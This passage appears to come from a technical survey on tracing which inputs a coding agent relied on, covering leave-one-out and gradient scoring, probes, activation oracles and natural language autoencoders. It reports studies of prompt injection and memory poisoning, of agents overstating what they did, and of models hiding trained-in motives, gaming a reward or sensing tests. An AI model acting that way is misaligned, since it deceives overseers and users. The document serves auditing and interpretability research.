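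An auditor can already save work by suggesting which inputs to test first. If it flags three of ten inputs, testing those three takes 80 runs (20 for each input and 20 unchanged), compared with 220 for all ten. Removing the other seven together takes another 20 runs and may reveal an important input that the auditor missed.

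## Scoring influence with a smaller open model

An investigator can also use a language model's next-token probabilities to measure how likely the recorded action was with and without an input. This doesn't require asking a model for its opinion or running the agent again. The model that acted would be best for this, but outsiders often can't get the necessary probabilities from a commercial service. They can instead use a smaller open model as a proxy.

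### Deleting an input and reading again

The proxy model reads the recorded history H and then the recorded action a, without writing anything of its own. It gives each token of the action a probability based on the text before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the action. The investigator then deletes input x and has the proxy read everything again. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, call the difference the leave-one-out score:

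score(x) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without x)

In the calendar example, the investigator might score only the part of the edit that names the zone. Suppose it consists of two tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| History | "Europe/" | "Berlin" | Both tokens | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | −0.33 |
| Without config.py | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.80 |
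| Without AGENTS.md | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.71 | −0.34 |

The score for config.py is 0.47, so the file makes the zone 1.6 times as likely. AGENTS.md, which affects the choice of module, scores only 0.01.

Scoring ten inputs takes 11 readings by the proxy, compared with 220 agent runs in the replay example. However, the later steps stay in the history, so the score measures only an input's direct effect.

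AttriBoT reduces the computation further by reusing results for the text before each deletion. It can also score whole paragraphs first and then score only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. In a test on questions about Wikipedia articles, the two had a correlation of 0.97. Together with a small proxy, these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster.

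### Why gradients are only local

A gradient scores every token at once. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called an embedding. After the model processes the text once, a backward calculation through it finds how quickly the action's log-probability would change if each of these numbers changed slightly. To score an input, the investigator adds up the sizes of these rates of change over all its tokens.

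The slope describes a tiny change, while removing an input is a large one. Suppose x is the strength of an input, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and the probability of the action is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 6x))

With the input present, p is 0.98 and the slope of log p is 0.11. Extending that slope in a straight line gives a drop of 0.11 in log-probability when the input is removed. The actual drop is 2.11, about twenty times as much, and p falls to 0.12. The curve is almost flat where the model is nearly certain, so an input can score low because it was so convincing. Adding up the sizes of the slopes also discards their direction, so an input that made the action less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely.

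### Tracing one answer back to its context

Researchers first developed these scores for single answers. In *TracLLM*, presented at the USENIX Security conference, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) use the term *context traceback* for finding the texts in a long prompt that contributed most to an answer. They planted the same malicious instruction at five random places in long documents, so that Llama 3.1 8B would give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Each method then had to name the five passages most responsible. These are the results on one of their three sets of documents:

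| Method | Share of named passages with planted text | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6% | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192.1 |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 4.2 |
| Shapley shares, 5 random orders | 68% | 455.9 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 403.7 |

Leave-one-out did badly because deleting one copy of the instruction left four others in place. The gradient did even worse, and the researchers suspect it becomes noisy in long texts.

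Scoring each passage alone works when any one copy is enough to produce the answer, but not when the answer depends on two passages together. In another test, one planted passage stated that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea", and a second told the model to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. Scoring each passage alone found 14% of the planted passages, while TracLLM found 95%. The test used GPT-4o-mini, whose probabilities were unavailable, so Wang, Zou and colleagues compared the wording of its outputs instead of using a smaller open model as a proxy.

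TracLLM divides the prompt into groups of passages, scores the groups, keeps the highest-scoring ones and halves them, repeating this until each group contains a single passage. It can score the groups at each stage with Shapley shares, which account for how groups work together. Ordinary Shapley shares, computed with 20 random orders, were about as accurate as TracLLM on the same documents but took 1,876 seconds per answer.

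Wang, Zou and colleagues also removed the five passages that TracLLM identified and ran the model again. With three copies of the instruction in the prompt, the attack's success rate fell from 77–96%, depending on the documents, to 3% or less. They did the same with a healthcare agent whose memory contained 50 past experiences, three of them malicious. Removing the five entries that TracLLM identified cut the success rate from 74–93% to 7% or less. This is good evidence that the method found texts the model relied on, although planted attacks are probably easier to find than ordinary influences. Llama 3.1 8B was both the model being tested and the model that scored the texts, so these tests don't show whether a proxy would have found the same texts.

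### From the run to the sentence

*The Why Behind the Action* applies this kind of scoring to whole runs. Qian and colleagues first split the run into components, each of which is one observation or one action. They then show the model the history one component at a time and measure how much each addition raises the log-probability of the recorded action:

gain of component i = log p(a | components 1 to i) − log p(a | components 1 to i − 1)

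Suppose the log-probability of the calendar edit is −12.0 after AGENTS.md, −9.5 after the issue, −4.5 after config.py, −4.0 after parser.py and −3.6 after the failing test. config.py produces the largest gain, 5.0. The test adds only 0.4, partly because the zone already appeared in an earlier input. If the assistant had run the test before opening config.py, the test would probably have received most of the credit. Adding inputs in order keeps redundant inputs from all scoring near zero, but it favours whichever of them came first.

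The analysis then moves to the sentences in the highest-scoring components. For each sentence s, Qian and colleagues calculate two scores, where C is the history up to and including that component:

drop = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

hold = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | C)

The drop is large if the action depends on the sentence, and the hold is large if the sentence is nearly enough to produce the action. They add the two scores, which cancels log p(a | C), so the total compares the action's log-probability given only the sentence with its log-probability given all the other text.

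Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs, seven of which they designed themselves. In one, a financial adviser told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The method traces this advice to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In another, a research assistant can't find a report online but claims to have found "alternative sources" and writes a manual based on them. The highest-scoring component is the user's request, which had described the report's findings in detail. This result contradicts the assistant's claim about its sources but is supported by its failed searches.

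A third case shows the limits of measuring only direct effects. A fitness trainer recommends gentle exercises to a user who had reported a knee injury. The trainer's own reply to that report scores highest, above the report itself. The reply may have been the more immediate influence, but an investigator who stops there will miss the report that led to it.

Five annotators marked the sentences they thought had most likely contributed to each action, looking only within the components the method had chosen. Qian and colleagues kept the sentences that all five had marked. Their method ranked one of these sentences first in 93.75% of the components, compared with 81.25% for leave-one-out. These percentages would fit 15 and 13 out of 16 components, a difference of only two. Because the annotators judged only sentences within the chosen components, this comparison doesn't test the choice of components.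 The same Llama 3.1 70B model produced the runs and scored them.

### Why an action needs a question

A single action can involve several decisions with different sources. In the calendar edit, the failing test could explain why the assistant changed parser.py, AGENTS.md could explain why it used zoneinfo, and config.py could explain why it chose Berlin. A method that identifies only one main cause for the whole edit would miss the other two.

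Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, therefore make the question part of the task. Their benchmark, A3Bench, contains 1,396 questions about recorded agent actions, mostly in customer service. Each question concerns one of four relations between an action and its history:

| Relation | What the question asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
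| Policy basis | Which rule governed the action? | A rule requires the customer's explicit "yes" before a cancellation |
| Parameter provenance | Where did a value in the action come from? | A ZIP code comes from an old order |
| Failure propagation | Which earlier failure led to the action? | A failed account search leads to a second search |
| Unsafe behaviour | What led to a harmful action? | A text file tells the agent to send money to a stranger |

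Every question has one annotated source, the point at which the relevant rule, value or event first took effect. Later steps that connect it to the action count as intermediate evidence. In the money example, the source is the text file, and the intermediate evidence is a search of the user's past transactions, which supplied the amount.

GPT-5.6 proposed the annotations and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 sources they both examined, but for 246 of the 1,396 questions, at least one of them flagged that another source was also plausible. In the failed account search, for instance, the annotated source is the first search, though the customer's wrong email address came before it.

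### Combining three small models

The method first turns the question into a choice between the recorded action and an alternative. For a question about a value, the alternative is an action that does not commit to that value. The proxy is given the history, followed by the two actions as options A and B. The method then computes a gradient that shows how strongly each token in the history affects the proxy's preference for the recorded action. It averages this preference over both orders of the options, in case the proxy is biased towards one letter.

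Each token's gradient score is then adjusted for its relevance to the question:

token score = gradient size × e^(R / τ)

R measures how similar the token's embedding is to the embeddings of the words in the question, and τ sets how much that similarity affects the score. Two of the three proxies use τ = 0.1, so a token with a similarity of 0.3 has its score multiplied by about 20, while one with a similarity of 0 keeps its original score. A step can therefore rank high partly because its words resemble the question. The method adds up the token scores in each step and divides the sum by the square root of the number of tokens in the step, which limits the advantage of long steps.

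Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues rank the steps separately with Qwen3.5-2B, Granite 3.3-2B and SmolLM3-3B, which have two to three billion parameters each. If all three models rank the same step first, that step is the answer. This happened for 37.9% of the questions, and the answer was right 77.2% of the time. For the other 62.1%, the answer also depends on an auditor, a fourth small model that reads the transcript and chooses from the steps that at least one of the other models ranked in its top three.

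The ranking depends on the question. In a test on 40 runs, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues changed only the question for each run and action. They scored each ranking as one divided by the position of the original question's source, so first place scores 1 and second scores 0.5. The average score was 0.671 with the original question, 0.510 with a vague question about the source of the action, and 0.355 with a question about another relation.

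### Against a frontier model

The main test used 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1. The small models together named the annotated source in 64.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received the question and transcript directly, did so in 60.4%, GPT-4.1 in 57.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55.6%. The 95% confidence intervals for the small models (61.2% to 67.8%) and Sonnet (57.3% to 63.6%) overlap. Combining the three rankings without the fourth model, which reads the transcript, gave 57.2%, so the lead over Sonnet depends on that model.

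The overall score hides large differences between the relations:

| Relation | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy basis | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Parameter provenance | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Failure propagation | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues left out the questions that reviewers had flagged, the small models still led overall, by 70.4% to 67.9%. But Sonnet led by 66.4% to 65.0% when each relation counted equally. The small models took 7.4 seconds per question and Sonnet took 14.1, although they ran on different hardware.

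The poor result on parameter provenance matters most for the question about Berlin. In 73.3% of these errors, the method chose a later mention of the value instead of its origin. In one run, the agent found the ZIP code 77242 in an old order at step 12, used it to update another order at step 17 and used it again at step 18. The small models traced the last use to step 17, while Sonnet correctly traced it to step 12. Values in code repositories also appear in many places, so the method might well choose the test output even if the zone first appeared in config.py.

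But GPT-4.1 may have copied the ZIP code from step 17. A3Bench scores methods on finding where a value first appeared, while an agent relied on whichever text made a difference to its action. A method can therefore lose points for correctly identifying a direct influence. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues state that their traces describe the visible history and not causes inside the acting model.

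The method was also tested on two existing benchmarks without retraining or retuning. Who&When contains failed runs by groups of agents, and the task is to find the step with the decisive error. The method found the exact step in 23.8% of the algorithm-generated examples and 15.5% of the hand-crafted ones. The best earlier methods, using GPT-4o, scored 16.6% and 8.8%. But random guessing scored 19.1% on the algorithm-generated examples, so the gain there is less impressive than it looks. On ATBench, where the task is to find the source of a risk in synthetic transcripts, the method scored 39.4%, 5.8 points above the best general-purpose model. The method transfers to other kinds of question, but its accuracy on them is still low.

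### Do the same inputs move both models?

The proxy's scores are informative about the original agent only if the proxy responds to the same inputs. AttriBoT provides the most direct evidence on this. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel had Llama 3.1 70B answer questions about Wikipedia articles, then compared its leave-one-out scores with smaller Llama models' scores for the same answers. The correlation was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.

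This is encouraging, but the models came from the same family and had similar training. A closed coding model may have no small open model in its family. The answers were also in a few sentences that most competent readers would pick out from the many irrelevant ones. AttriBoT's approximate scores matched human labels of the important sentences better than they matched the large model's scores. A proxy may therefore be better at finding the sentences a reader should use than the ones a particular model relied on.

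Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues compared proxies on 255 questions about runs by Qwen3.5-9B, whose parameters are available. Two Granite models were much less likely than Qwen3.5-9B to reproduce the recorded actions, but they ranked the annotated sources higher. The researchers conclude that a useful proxy doesn't have to behave like the acting model. That is reasonable if the goal is to find annotated sources, but it doesn't show that the Granite models responded to the same inputs as Qwen3.5-9B, because the comparison never measured which inputs had changed Qwen3.5-9B's actions.

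Memory is one likely source of disagreement. A small proxy that had never learned the published fix would need config.py to predict "Berlin" and would give the file a high score, even if the calendar assistant had memorised the fix. Differences in training could also cause disagreement, for example if the acting model had learned to follow AGENTS.md closely and the proxy had not. Like an auditor that reads the transcript, the proxy can't tell apart two agents with identical transcripts.

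A proper test would use an open-weight coding agent, so that researchers could compute leave-one-out scores with the agent itself and also rerun it with inputs removed. Proxies from other model families would score the same runs. In some of those runs, the agent should not have needed the obvious input, for example because it had memorised the fix. The assumption would fail for that agent if the proxies predicted the effects of removal no better than a simple search for similar wording. It would also fail, at least for attributing individual edits, if the proxies did well on average but kept scoring the obvious file highest when the agent had not needed it.

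Even when an agent is closed, researchers can check a proxy's rankings by removing the agent's inputs, just as they can check an auditor's answers. AttriBoT's correlations and A3Bench scores can't replace that check.

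## Reading the agent's internal activations

Two agents can produce identical transcripts even if one memorised the published fix and the other took the time zone from config.py. Auditor models and proxies cannot distinguish them, but the agents' activations might differ. As a language model processes each token, every layer passes an updated list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In the two coding models discussed below, each list has 2,048 numbers, which a human reader cannot interpret.

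Researchers have developed many tools for interpreting an agent's activations, including three that give fairly direct answers. A probe is a simple classifier that answers one fixed question about an activation. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text.

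### Probes on coding agents

Most probes use logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, to make −log p small when the right answer is yes and −log(1 − p) small when it is no.

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) used probes to find out what a coding agent's activations contain about the code it is editing. They collected 22,714 runs of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks in more programming languages. After every edit, they saved the code and checked whether it parsed, passed the tests, failed fewer tests than at the start, or broke a test that used to pass.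 They trained probes to predict each result from the activations.

The probes did clearly better than chance. For fully correct code, the AUC reached 0.83 with Qwen and 0.73 with Laguna on SWE-bench Verified. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The test tasks never appeared in the training data, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. Probes for full and partial correctness had AUCs from 0.63 to 0.78 on the benchmark they were not trained on.

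Silva and colleagues also trained separate probes to predict whether the code would be correct a given number of steps later. For Laguna, the AUC fell from about 0.77 for the current code to 0.55 at 25 steps on SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro. They conclude that the model represents the results of edits it has not yet made. But the median run has only two edits, so the agent may often have already written the code whose correctness is being predicted. The activations may also show that a task is easy, which would help predict success any number of steps ahead. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out either explanation, so the evidence is much stronger for current code than for future edits.

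None of these probes shows which inputs the agent relied on. In the calendar example, one of them might predict that the edit to parser.py will pass the test, but it would make the same prediction whether Berlin came from config.py or from the issue. A probe for reliance would need training examples with known reliance, which would have to come from replays.

### Reports about files the agent could not read

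An agent that cannot open a required file sometimes guesses or uses another source, then reports that it did the task as asked. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, built a probe to detect such reports. They gave agents tasks in which a file was unreadable or a download unavailable, along with similar tasks in which everything worked. Three open-weight models produced 3,210 usable runs, and in 940 of them the final report overstated what the agent had done. Agents that admitted the failure or disclosed the substitute source counted as faithful.

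The probe's input joins activations from several points in the run:

z = [first step; weighted average of the last few steps before the report; final step]

The first step contains information about the original task, and the average gives more weight to later steps. The activations come from the last token before each of the model's responses, so the probe can give a score before the model writes the report. On held-out tasks, the probe's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93, depending on the model. The best language-model judge for each agent, which read the written record, scored between 0.825 and 0.844.

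This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples of similar tasks, while the judges (GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2) were not. The choice of tasks also helps the probe. Every overstated report came from a task that the agent couldn't complete as asked, so a probe that detected only failed tools would rule out all the successful runs. Distinguishing honest reports of failure from false claims of success is harder, and the overall AUC combines performance on both problems.

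Xu, Song and colleagues then used the score during runs. When it passed 0.5, the software sent the agent a request to check its claims against the evidence it had obtained. With a neutral prompt, the share of overstated reports fell from 73.6% to 16.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 19.3% for Gemma3-12B. The main comparison did not include a condition where every agent got this request regardless of its score, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the probe.

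Reviewers can use MCAIR's score to check an agent's self-reports. The score can indicate that an agent may be claiming to have used a file it never read, though a good tool-call log would often show this too. The score does not show which source the agent relied on instead.

### Activation oracles

A probe can answer only the question it was built for. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer a wide range of questions about activations in plain words. Each oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trained parameters. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, the software adds an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h:

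h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The formula keeps the direction of v but rescales it to the length of h, so activations from different places have a similar effect on the oracle.

The oracle is trained on about a million examples to make the known correct answer more probable. Some examples are questions about the instructions the target model received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle must predict the words just before or after the place where the activations came from.

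Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without using it. The oracles identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. They warn that oracles are often wrong and usually produce an answer even when their confidence is low.

An investigator could take the activations from just before the calendar assistant wrote "Europe/Berlin" and ask an oracle which file the zone came from. The three kinds of training example don't directly teach the oracle to identify sources. It might produce a plausible file name, as an auditor model could, so the investigator would need to know how far to trust the answer.

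Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, again with secret words. They tested each method on 6,000 samples for each of four oracles. The simplest method asks the oracle to state its confidence as a number. Another gives it a list of 20 candidate words and calculates the probability of each. In this table, AUC measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

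| Target model | Correct, free answer | Correct, from list | AUC, stated number | AUC, from list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.516 | 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.500 | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.531 | 0.959 |

The oracles' stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether they are right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Providing the list of 20 words helps because most wrong answers given without it named none of those words. These answers were often generic words such as "secret" or "password", which take probability away from the right answer. When no list is available, Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question twenty times and using the level of agreement among the answers as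 the confidence.

The list method seems well suited to finding which inputs an agent relied on, because an investigator can list the inputs in the transcript. But it always returns something from the list, so if the assistant had memorised the published fix and the list contained only files, every possible result would be wrong. The good results also come from a task with one exact answer, so an investigator would have to check the method again on edits whose sources are known.

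### Blind spots that oracles learn

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model under investigation can make things worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained an oracle on each copy. They then compared oracles trained on the original model, on copies hiding a different word, and on a copy hiding the same word.

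The results were clearest for copies that gave hints about their word and were fine-tuned only on this game. The oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word in 94% of cases, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word. The differences were smaller for copies that refused to discuss the word, but training an oracle on a copy with the same word still gave no reliable advantage.

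Probes could still detect the hidden word in the oracle's activations even when the oracle didn't name it, which suggests that training had changed what the oracle reports. One possible reason is that a word present in every training example doesn't help the oracle tell one answer from another. If so, an oracle trained on a coding assistant that always receives the same AGENTS.md might learn to leave that file out of its answers. An experiment with five secret words doesn't establish that this happens, but it is a reason to test an oracle on inputs that are always present.

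### Natural language autoencoders

The training of probes and oracles requires right answers, which are hard to get for most of what activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by using the activation itself as the check. A model called the verbalizer, V, turns an activation h into a short text. A second model, the reconstructor R, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

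loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for texts that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. Both start as copies of the target model and are first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the verbalizer produces nonsense. The trained autoencoders recover 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

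This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the two models hadn't developed a private code. False details are a bigger problem. One explanation of a couplet about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than specific details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

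An autoencoder helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the autoencoder's explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the obvious suspect, had appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. The autoencoder suggested the idea, but the evidence for it came from the changed prompt and the training data.

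### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, turned the activations at those tokens into text, and had another model check each text for signs of test awareness. They flagged a transcript if the checking model found such signs in any of its texts. Two researchers labelled 186 of the texts by hand and agreed with the checking model on 97% of them.

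Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, reports that this method flagged 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems. It also flagged 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned being tested in them. It flagged less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. It flagged two of 50 sampled internal Claude Code transcripts, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

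No one can directly observe whether the model represents something as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Adding an activation pattern associated with being tested raised the measure in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in each, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

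These checks support the direction of the results, but the percentages depend heavily on the rule that one token in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the model's visible statements did, because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant passage. The results also don't show that awareness changed the model's behaviour, since a model may recognise a SWE-bench task and still write the patch it would write for a real user.

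### An auditing experiment

The second main experiment tested whether an autoencoder helps discover a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the models that score responses during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

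An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the model and used different sets of tools. To win, it had to establish that the odd behaviours, such as the chocolate, came from the model's knowledge of reward-model biases. Anthropic reports that the agent won 12 to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and no access to the training data. Without an autoencoder it won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

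The improvement is substantial, but the auditor still failed in most attempts. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. It mainly helped the auditor connect them to a common cause. The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. This is useful for discovering what a model knows, but it further complicates questions about reliance, because a statement in the text may come from the verbalizer's own parameters instead of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could in principle draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. For example, a verbalizer copied from a model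 that had memorised the calendar fix might mention Berlin even if the activation contained nothing about it.

### Information that is present but not used

A model can represent information that doesn't affect its action. In one case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then used its own result.

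Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool result, and one for "ends in 91" was active on the original problem. Both contributed to the final answer, but the second had more influence. A probe that detected 492 in the activations would have been correct, even though the model did not answer 492. The simplest evidence that the model relied more on the original problem comes from rigging the tool, because the two sources disagreed and the answer matched only the problem.

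Jai Sood tested the gap between presence and use more systematically in an independent post titled *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*. Sood asked two small open models, one Qwen and one Gemma, opinion questions with and without pressure toward a particular option. The prompt might describe a person who preferred option C, or claim that most people in a survey had chosen it. If the model changed its answer to the suggested option, Sood labelled it as swayed. This label is close to the definition of reliance, since it compares what the model did with and without the input.

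Sood then turned the activation at the end of each pressured prompt into text and trained a simple word-based classifier on the texts. With the invented person, the classifier could usually tell which option the pressure favoured (AUC 0.814) and almost always which answer the model gave (0.992). It could barely tell whether the pressure had changed the answer. A probe on the same activations did better:

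| Pressure | Autoencoder's text | Model's answer alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person's preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| Claimed survey result | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

For these two kinds of pressure, the text was no more useful than the answer itself for telling whether the model had been influenced. Text describing how the model registered the survey and then chose C is almost no evidence that the survey caused the choice. The probe's score of 0.859 shows that the activations contained information about whether the model had been swayed.

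The result is less clear on another set of questions, where the classifier predicted the change with an AUC between 0.83 and 0.92. That set has only 32 distinct claims, and the pressure changed 47% of the answers, which may have made prediction easier. Sood suspects that the training objective explains the omission, because adding a true sentence about the influence didn't help the reconstructor any more than adding a false one. But this is weak support, because the test used the set of 32 claims, where the texts already predicted the change fairly well.

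The classifier uses only words and short phrases, so it may miss meaning that a careful reader would notice. A language-model judge is not an easy replacement. When Sood planted a unique word in the text from every swayed run, a judge asked to pick the swayed run from each pair was right only 43.0% of the time for one model and 70.5% for the other. The experiments used single questions to small models, and the results may not hold for agents or larger autoencoders.

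Even so, a similar probe could have a practical use. Researchers could run a coding agent many times with and without config.py, label the runs by whether the file mattered, and train a probe to predict those labels from the agent's activations. If the probe worked on new repositories, it could estimate the result of a replay with much less compute. But it might just learn to recognise the kinds of task in which a settings file usually matters, so researchers would need to test it on runs in which the agent ignored such a file.

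### Changing the activations

To show that a piece of internal information affects an action, an investigator can change that information and let the model continue. This resembles a replay, except that the text stays the same:

effect = P(a | H) − P(a | H, with activation h changed)

An autoencoder offers one way to choose the change. The researcher edits the verbalizer's text, has the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and calls the difference between them Δ. The researcher then adds this difference to the model's own activation, scaled by a chosen strength α:

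h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a case where two inputs conflicted. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. That comparison alone shows that the model relied on the formula. The researchers then took the texts describing the activation at the formula's last token and changed "reward" to "penalty". Adding the resulting difference in activation at that one token made odd numbers much more common, while a random change in activation had less effect.

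This is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward affected its choice in this toy problem. The result may not generalise far. The share of even answers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour through Claude's public interface. The two inputs also called for opposite answers, whereas config.py and the test output in the calendar example both point to Berlin.

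For the calendar edit, the investigator could record the activations for the zone in config.py, both as it is and with the zone changed to Europe/Madrid. Replacing all the Berlin activations with the Madrid ones and letting the model recompute everything after them would be much the same as editing the file. The investigator could learn something new by changing only what the model takes directly from config.py when it writes the edit, and leaving everything the assistant wrote after reading the file as it was. If the edit then changed to Madrid, the assistant was probably drawing on the file directly and not only on its own later notes.

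A failed intervention would be much weaker evidence than a successful one. In a test on rhyming couplets, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the verbalizer's text, and the model's rhyme changed as intended only about half the time. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used the layer in which earlier work had found the plan for the rhyme. An investigator who chooses the wrong layer or token could therefore conclude that an important input did nothing. Redundant inputs cause the same problem here as in replays.

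### Access to the weights

All of these methods require the model's weights. For a closed model, normally only the developer has these, so a company that uses Codex or Claude Code cannot apply a probe to its own runs. It could read the activations of an open proxy model, but these would show only what the proxy represents.

A second limit, mainly for autoencoders, is the amount of computation they need. Part of the training for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use on more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript. The coding runs that Silva and colleagues collected had a median length of 36,000 tokens, so an investigator would have to choose which passages to analyze and could miss the one that matters. Probes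 need far less computation and can score every step.

A developer doesn't have to save the activations during a run, because running the same model on the same tokens again produces almost the same activations. This requires the exact tokens, including any hidden reasoning and compacted text. If the log doesn't contain them, the developer can't recompute the activations from the original run.

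## Testing an auditor against logs, self-reports and independent judges

Investigators can use an auditor model, a proxy's scores or a probe to infer which inputs an agent relied on, but they need to check the results. The most direct check is to replay the run, but many runs can't be repeated. Investigators can more often compare an auditor's answers with the log, the agent's self-report, or the labels of an independent judge, which is a person or model that labels the same case without seeing the auditor's answer. Each of these comparisons misses some errors.

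### What a log can rule out

A log can show when an auditor names a text the model never received, but it can't show that an auditor's answer is right. An auditor that leaves out a file the agent opened may be correct, since the agents in *ContextBench* viewed a lot of relevant code that they didn't later list.

In the calendar example, the auditor named AGENTS.md, parser.py and the failing test. All three reached the model before the edit, so a complete log gives no reason to reject any of them. Checking only a list of tool calls would wrongly rule out AGENTS.md. The check also needs the order of events. The model received the passing test result only after the edit, so an auditor that named it as an influence on the edit would be wrong.

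An auditor can pass this check without any skill, either by naming nothing or by naming every input the model received. A pass rate therefore means little without the number of inputs the auditor named and the pass rate for random choices. If 10 of 12 candidate inputs reached the model, a randomly chosen input would pass 83% of the time.

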